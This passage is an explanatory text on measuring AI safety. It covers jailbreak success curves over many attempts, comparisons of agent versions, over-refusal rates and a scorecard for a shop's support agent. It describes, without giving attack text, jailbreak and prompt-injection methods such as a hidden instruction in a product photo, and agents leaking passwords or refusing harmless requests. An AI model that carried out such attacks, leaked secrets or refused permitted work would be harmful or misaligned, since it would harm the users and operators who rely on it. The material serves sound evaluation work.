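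*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) argued that the share of goals still unbroken does not follow a fixed power law as attempts increase. In its experiments, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share by about a fifth if the exponent is 0.1, and by 99% if it is 2. A power law fitted to the early attempts would therefore greatly underestimate how many goals are eventually broken.

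Biroli replaces the beta distribution with an approximately log-normal one, in which the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve and fewer goals are extremely hard. Biroli fitted both distributions to results with up to 100 altered versions of each request, then used them to predict the share of goals still unbroken after as many as 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, and the beta predictions by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Nine of the 12 forecasts of attack success by Feng and colleagues were too low, which is consistent with this result because a rising exponent would make a beta forecast too low.

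The fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 answers per request, which is three times the number of attempts it forecast. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how to reduce testing.

Biroli also disputes a different pattern, in which the unbroken share first follows a power law and then starts to fall exponentially. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe it with the formula

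unbroken share after *k* attempts ≈ *C* × *k*^(−*ν*) × e^(−*μk*).

The proposed explanation is that the exponential term depends on the strength of the attack. If some requests remain almost perfectly safe under attack, *μ* is zero and only the power law remains. An attack strong enough to give even the safest request some minimum chance of failure makes *μ* positive, and the exponential term eventually dominates.

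Biroli attributes the exponential fall to the limited number of requests in every test, one of which must be the hardest. Once the other requests have almost certainly been broken, the curve depends on that one alone, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken always falls exponentially. When Biroli repeated the calculation with random subsets of the requests, the exponential fall began later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

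However, the list's size can't explain the changing exponent. With a stricter judge, the exponent kept rising even though some requests were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts, so the hardest request did not yet dominate the result.

It is hard to tell whether the exponential fall reflects the attack or the size of the list. A stronger attack raises the success probability of the hardest request on a list, so the fall begins sooner under either explanation. Biroli's attacks also used random changes to the request, while Halder and colleagues used optimised changes, which Biroli's model doesn't cover. Running the same optimised attack on a much longer list would help to decide between the two explanations. The fall probably reflects the size of the list if its starting point moves, and the attack if it doesn't.

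Biroli's results come from open models with three to nine billion parameters, and they depend heavily on the judge. In a human check of 500 answers from one of the Qwen models, only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter judge. The log-normal model gave better forecasts than the beta distribution with either judge, but its absolute success rates don't measure how often real harm occurs.

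For the shop, the dispute over which distribution to use matters most in long forecasts. On one of the Qwen models, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. An operator that has tested 100 attempts can use either to forecast 300, but should publish both forecasts for 10,000.

### What the estimates assume about unseen inputs

All of these methods go beyond the data, but in different directions.

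| Method | From | To | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | a sample of answers to one request | all answers to that request | the substitute often produces every important kind of failure |
| Tail extrapolation | hundreds of requests | up to 1,000 times as many | new requests come from the same source, and the line stays straight |
| Best-of-*N* estimation | about 100 attempts per goal | 1,000 or more | attempts are independent, and the attack, judge and kind of goal stay the same |

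Importance sampling estimates risk only for the requests it is applied to, so it needs no assumptions about others. To predict the risk of unseen requests, Angell and colleagues combined it with extreme value theory. They randomly divided 7,725 rewritten requests, used 30% to make a forecast, and found that it matched the other 70% well. But the rewritten requests came from only 309 originals, each with 25 versions. If the versions were assigned individually, almost every original had versions in both groups. In that case, the test shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings, but doesn't show whether it can do so for new requests.

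Tail extrapolation and best-of-*N* estimation cover unseen cases only if those cases resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test a change in the source of the requests. Feng and colleagues state that their fitted values apply only to the chosen requests and setup. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers.

A new kind of attack breaks these assumptions because its success probability may be unrelated to those of old ones. Suppose the shop has correctly estimated that its agent leaks a password in one of a million tasks. Someone then finds that a hidden instruction in a product photo works half the time, and uses it in one of every 100,000 tasks. The new attack adds 0.5 × 1/100,000, or five leaks per million tasks, so the total is six times the estimate. More samples of the old tasks would have made the estimate more precise, but would not have revealed the photo attack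 or how often people would use it.

Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using the requests the model receives. At the shop, this could reveal that photos had become risky before many attacks succeeded, but only after someone had started sending photos.

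## How can two versions of an agent be compared?

The kitchenware shop is considering moving its agent to a newer model and wants to know whether the new version would be safer. In a fair test, each version is tested with the same attacks, attempt budget, judge, tools and safeguards, so only the model differs. If someone also edits the shop's filter between the two tests, nobody will be able to tell which change caused a difference in the results.

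Settings can also change by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, corrects an error of this kind. Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking", meaning the model answered without reasoning first. The models were in fact thinking in those runs because a default setting had changed.

If a developer has to change the test, it should also run the new test on older versions of the agent. Anthropic did this for a test in which an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model. The company removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded one of the graders, then ran the new test eight times on each of four models.

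An adaptive attacker won't send both versions the same messages, because it reacts to their replies. The shop can still test both with the same attacker and give it the same goals, budget and information each time.

### Pairing results by goal

Say the shop tries 500 attack goals, once each, against both versions. The old version fails on 40 goals (8%) and the new one on 25 (5%).

| | New version fails | New version resists |
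|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 20 | 20 |
| Old version resists | 5 | 455 |

If the shop treats these as two unrelated samples, the improvement is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just below 0 to about 6, so the shop can't rule out that nothing changed.

Pairing the results by goal gives a clearer answer. The versions had the same result on 475 goals, so only the other 25 help show which version is safer. The new version did better on 20 of those. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The paired 95% interval for the improvement is 1.1 to 4.9 points. If each goal were attempted several times, the shop would compare the two success rates for each goal and average the differences.

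Readers can pair two versions' results only if the developer publishes them for each task. In a test of 112 malicious computer tasks, Anthropic reports refusal rates of 85.71% for Mythos 5.1 and 93.75% for Opus 5, equivalent to 16 and 7 failures if each task was run once. The strength of the evidence for a difference depends on which tasks each model failed, and these totals don't show that. If Mythos 5.1 failed the same seven tasks as Opus 5 and nine more, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.004). If the two models failed entirely different tasks, the evidence would be much weaker (*p* = 0.09).

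### How many cases are enough?

Before testing, the shop should decide how small a change it needs to detect. Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For two unpaired samples, the number of cases needed per version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

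where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

These must be independent cases, so ten attempts at each of 230 goals would not be enough.

Testing both versions on the same goals can reduce the number of goals needed. If *d* is the share of goals on which the two versions' results differ, the shop needs about 7.84 × *d* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² goals.

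| For a fall from 2% to 1% | Goals with different results (*d*) | Goals needed |
|---|---|---|
| The two versions' failures are unrelated | 2.96% | about 2,300 |
| The new version fails on a few goals that the old one resisted | 1.4% | about 1,100 |
| The new version fails only where the old one did | 1.0% | about 800 |

A small test can easily miss a serious regression. With 200 unpaired cases per version, the shop would fail to detect a doubling from 2% to 4% almost four times out of five. A finding of "no significant change" is therefore weak reassurance unless the test was large. It is better to choose the largest acceptable rise in advance and approve the new version only if the whole confidence interval for the rise is below that limit.

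### Twenty categories, one false alarm

If the shop splits its failures into 20 categories and tests each at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm (20 × 0.05) even if nothing has changed. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

OpenAI compared simulated traffic for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at a 10% significance level, without correcting for the number of categories. Two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. At that level, about one in ten unchanged categories will appear to have changed, so either result could be noise. A lenient level is still reasonable for a first screening, because missing a real regression is usually worse than investigating a false alarm.

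The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 categories, the level for each falls from 5% to 0.25%, and detecting a drop from 2% to 1% would take about 4,400 unpaired cases per version instead of 2,300. Retesting only the suspicious categories on new cases often takes less testing. A false alarm has about a 1 in 40 chance of recurring in the same direction.

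### Tests built from an older model's failures

Developers often test a new model on the prompts that the existing one handles badly. This shows whether the known problems have gone away, but it biases the comparison in the new model's favor. If two equally safe versions each fail on 500 of 10,000 prompts and share 300 of those failures, the new version will fail on only 300 of the old version's 500 failed prompts and appear safer.

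| Where the test prompts come from | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 prompts | 5% | 5% |
| The old version's 500 failures | 100% | 60% |
| The 700 prompts on which either version fails | 71% | 71% |

The second test leaves out the 200 prompts on which only the new version fails. Including both versions' failures removes the bias in this case, as does using prompts chosen without regard to their results.

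OpenAI's static jailbreak evaluation for GPT-6 Astra is biased against earlier GPT models. The test replays a fixed set of attacks involving biology, violence and cybersecurity. The attacks were written by models, including GPT-Red, that were told to jailbreak those earlier models. OpenAI says that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected and don't represent production traffic.

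A second problem is that Astra may mainly have learned to resist the style of the attackers OpenAI used to train it. Half the prompts in each evaluation therefore came from an attacker OpenAI had not used to generate training data. If Astra resists those too, its robustness extends beyond the attackers it trained against.

The held-out half doesn't remove the first bias, since its prompts were also designed to break earlier models. It also can't measure how Astra would do against an attacker who studies Astra itself, or one with ideas that neither of OpenAI's attackers would produce. The two halves are most useful when reported separately, because a model that refuses 99% of the familiar attacks and 85% of the held-out ones would score 92% overall, which would hide the gap.

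In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is large, but if the prompts were chosen because they worked on Sol or its predecessors, some of the improvement would have appeared even if Astra were no safer overall.

Public contests cause a similar bias. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models in the contest, so those models tend to do worse when Gray Swan later turns the attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some older models that a customer may still use.

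### Safety without over-refusal

An agent that refuses every request has a jailbreak rate of zero but helps nobody. A safety rate therefore needs to appear alongside the over-refusal rate, the share of permitted requests that the agent refuses.

The permitted requests in the test should resemble forbidden ones. At the shop, a customer might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, or claim a voucher for a parcel that really was late. If the test contains only questions about opening hours, even an overcautious agent will score well. Anthropic's harmless requests cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful ones.

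The two rates can go on one chart, with over-refusal on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful requests handled safely on the vertical. The ideal agent is in the top left corner. An agent that refuses everything is in the top right, one that never refuses is in the bottom left, and one that refuses at random lies on the diagonal between them.

A new version is better on both axes if its point is higher and further left. It is also an improvement if it is better on one axis and level on the other. Economists call either case a Pareto improvement. If the new point is higher but further right, the new version may just be more cautious. To find out, the shop can test each version with several system prompts, from permissive to strict, and join each version's points into a curve. If the new curve is above the old one throughout, the new version is better at telling harmful requests from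 harmless ones.

OpenAI reports a Pareto improvement for Astra over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. Its helpfulness measure also accounts for unnecessary caveats, which an ordinary refusal count would miss. Other releases have involved a trade-off. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the opposite trade-off. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

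The same two models can even give different answers in different settings, as these results from Anthropic show:

| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone: harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% (±0.73) | 96.34% (±0.16) |
| Model alone: harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.09% (±0.02) |
| With the claude.ai system prompt: harmful requests handled safely | 99.53% (±0.08) | 98.54% (±0.14) |
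| With the claude.ai system prompt: harmless requests refused | 0.34% (±0.06) | 0.47% (±0.08) |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 is less safe than Opus 5 but refuses slightly fewer harmless requests. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer website, Fable 5.1 is both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The safety gap without a system prompt comes mainly from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then add practical details meant to reduce harm, which a deliberately strict grader often counted as failures.

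### The bare model or the whole product?

A test of the bare model leaves out the operator's instructions, filters and permission checks. It helps a developer judge whether safety training worked, and helps the shop choose a model and estimate what would happen if a filter broke. The shop should base its decision to release the new version on a test of the whole product, because that is what customers and attackers will interact with.

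A system prompt can make a large difference. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time on its own and 94% with the claude.ai system prompt. Companies that build on the model alone don't get that prompt, and Anthropic encourages them to add their own protections. The shop would still need to test its agent with its own instructions.

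Over-refusal also needs to be tested on the whole product, because filters can block legitimate requests before they reach the model, even if the model alone has a 0% over-refusal rate. The figures in the table above exclude Anthropic's production filters. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless cybersecurity work, though less than the filters on Fable 5 did at launch.

The shop also can't calculate the product's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its layers, because the attacks that get past the model may be the same ones that get past the filter. In Anthropic's coding tests, probes that look for planted instructions cut the success rate of injection attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 31 to 18 out of 40.

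In a product test, the named model may not be the one that answers. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in the coding test that received a valid response, so the 9.26% mostly measures that model. Anthropic found no successful attacks among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If those requests are independent, the rule of three puts the attack success rate on such requests below about 0.8%, but the filter may have let only the easier ones through. For a programmer who uses Anthropic's coding agent, the 2.05% is more relevant than the 9.26%, because the agent's default auto mode includes the probes.

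### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The table compares two system cards from September 2026. Anthropic published a newer card in November, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main measures | share of fixed jailbreaks refused; share of goals on which the model resists every adaptive attempt | share of harmful requests answered harmlessly; share of conversations handled appropriately throughout |
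| Over-refusal | a chart of helpfulness against safety | refusal rates for harmless requests |
| Attempt budget | a curve for adaptive jailbreaks; 1, 10 and 15 attempts for Gray Swan's injections | 1, 10 and 15 attempts for Gray Swan's injections; 200 per scenario for coding injections |
| Layer tested | bare model for jailbreaks; safeguards on for Gray Swan's test | with and without the claude.ai prompt for harmful requests; with and without probes for coding injections |
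| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for fixed jailbreaks | margins for harmful and harmless requests, but none for coding injections or malicious computer tasks |
| Comparison with older cards | scores outside the current table generally not directly comparable | older models' scores may differ from earlier cards because of updates to the tests |

Ignoring the warnings in the last row can lead to serious misreadings. Anthropic's July card reported a 0.45% success rate for injection attempts against Mythos 5 in 40 coding scenarios. The September card reports 9.70% for Fable 5, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. These rates come from different tests, so they don't show that the model became 20 times worse. The newer test includes the switch to Opus 4.8, which answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5, and the attacker may have changed as well.

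The old model in a comparison can change too. OpenAI says its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched. The shop should therefore save every reply from its tests, so that a new judge can grade the old version's replies even after the developer has retired the model.

Comparing figures from different companies takes even more care. With 15 attempts per scenario, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 8.5% against Astra. The tests were similar in size, with 1,804 and 1,810 attacks respectively. But Astra ran with its safeguards on, while Fable 5.1 ran without its injection probes and passed 23% of runs to Opus 4.8. The missing probes should have made Fable 5.1 easier to attack, so they don't explain its lower rate. The result favours Fable 5.1 on these attacks, though Astra might do better on attacks from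 other contests.

Some published comparisons are provisional. OpenAI described its adaptive jailbreak results for GPT-5.6, including apparent regressions, as "directional rather than definitive" and expected more variation when many attempts are allowed. Anthropic prints the best score in each table in bold but notes in several tables that this ignores the margin of error.

### A scorecard for the support agent

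The shop's scorecard should fit on one page and begin with the conditions: the dates, both version numbers, the whole product with its usual safeguards, and one judge, with people checking every flagged reply. The results could look like this:

| Measure | Cases | Old version | New version | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, ten attempts per goal | 400 goals | 12.0% | 8.0% | −4.0 (−6.9 to −1.1) |
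| Toxic replies to provocation | 1,000 messages | 1.5% | 1.8% | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) |
| Policy leaks, ten attempts per item | 300 confidential items | 3.0% | 5.0% | +2.0 (−0.1 to +4.1) |
| Over-refusal | 1,000 permitted requests | 3.0% | 2.2% | −0.8 (−1.9 to +0.3) |
| Jailbreaks in replayed ordinary tasks | 3,000 tasks | 0 | 0 | too few to compare |
| Toxicity in replayed ordinary tasks | 3,000 tasks | 2 | 2 | too few to compare |
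| Policy leaks in replayed ordinary tasks | 3,000 tasks | 3 | 4 | too few to compare |

Below the table, the shop should describe the worst new failure of each kind. In this example, the new version gave away the password to the shop's e-mail account, which the old version never did.

The shop should also set its limits before it sees the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear how high a biology score would have to be to trigger its next risk threshold. If the shop had decided to accept a new version only when the interval rules out a rise of more than two points, this version would pass on jailbreaks and toxicity but fail on leaks.

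A manager may prefer a single score because it is easy to follow from month to month. A team that has committed to one score can't pick whichever measure happened to improve, and making one comparison instead of many reduces false alarms. A single score also gives a developer that tries 50 versions of a system prompt a way to sort them.

But whether the average rises or falls depends on the weights. The unweighted average of the three attack rates falls from 5.5% to 4.9%, so the new version looks safer although it leaks more. If leaks count twice as much as jailbreaks and toxicity, the average rises from 4.9% to 5.0%. Neither average is itself a rate, because the jailbreak rate is a share of goals, the toxicity rate a share of replies and the leak rate a share of confidential items.

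Money would be a more meaningful common unit. The shop could multiply the expected monthly number of each failure by its cost and add the results. However, it would need to know how many attacks to expect, which its tests can't measure, and to put a price on insulting a customer. A combined score is good enough for choosing which of the 50 prompts to test properly. For the release, the shop should apply a separate limit to each row. In this case, it should fix the password leak and rerun the leak test on new cases.
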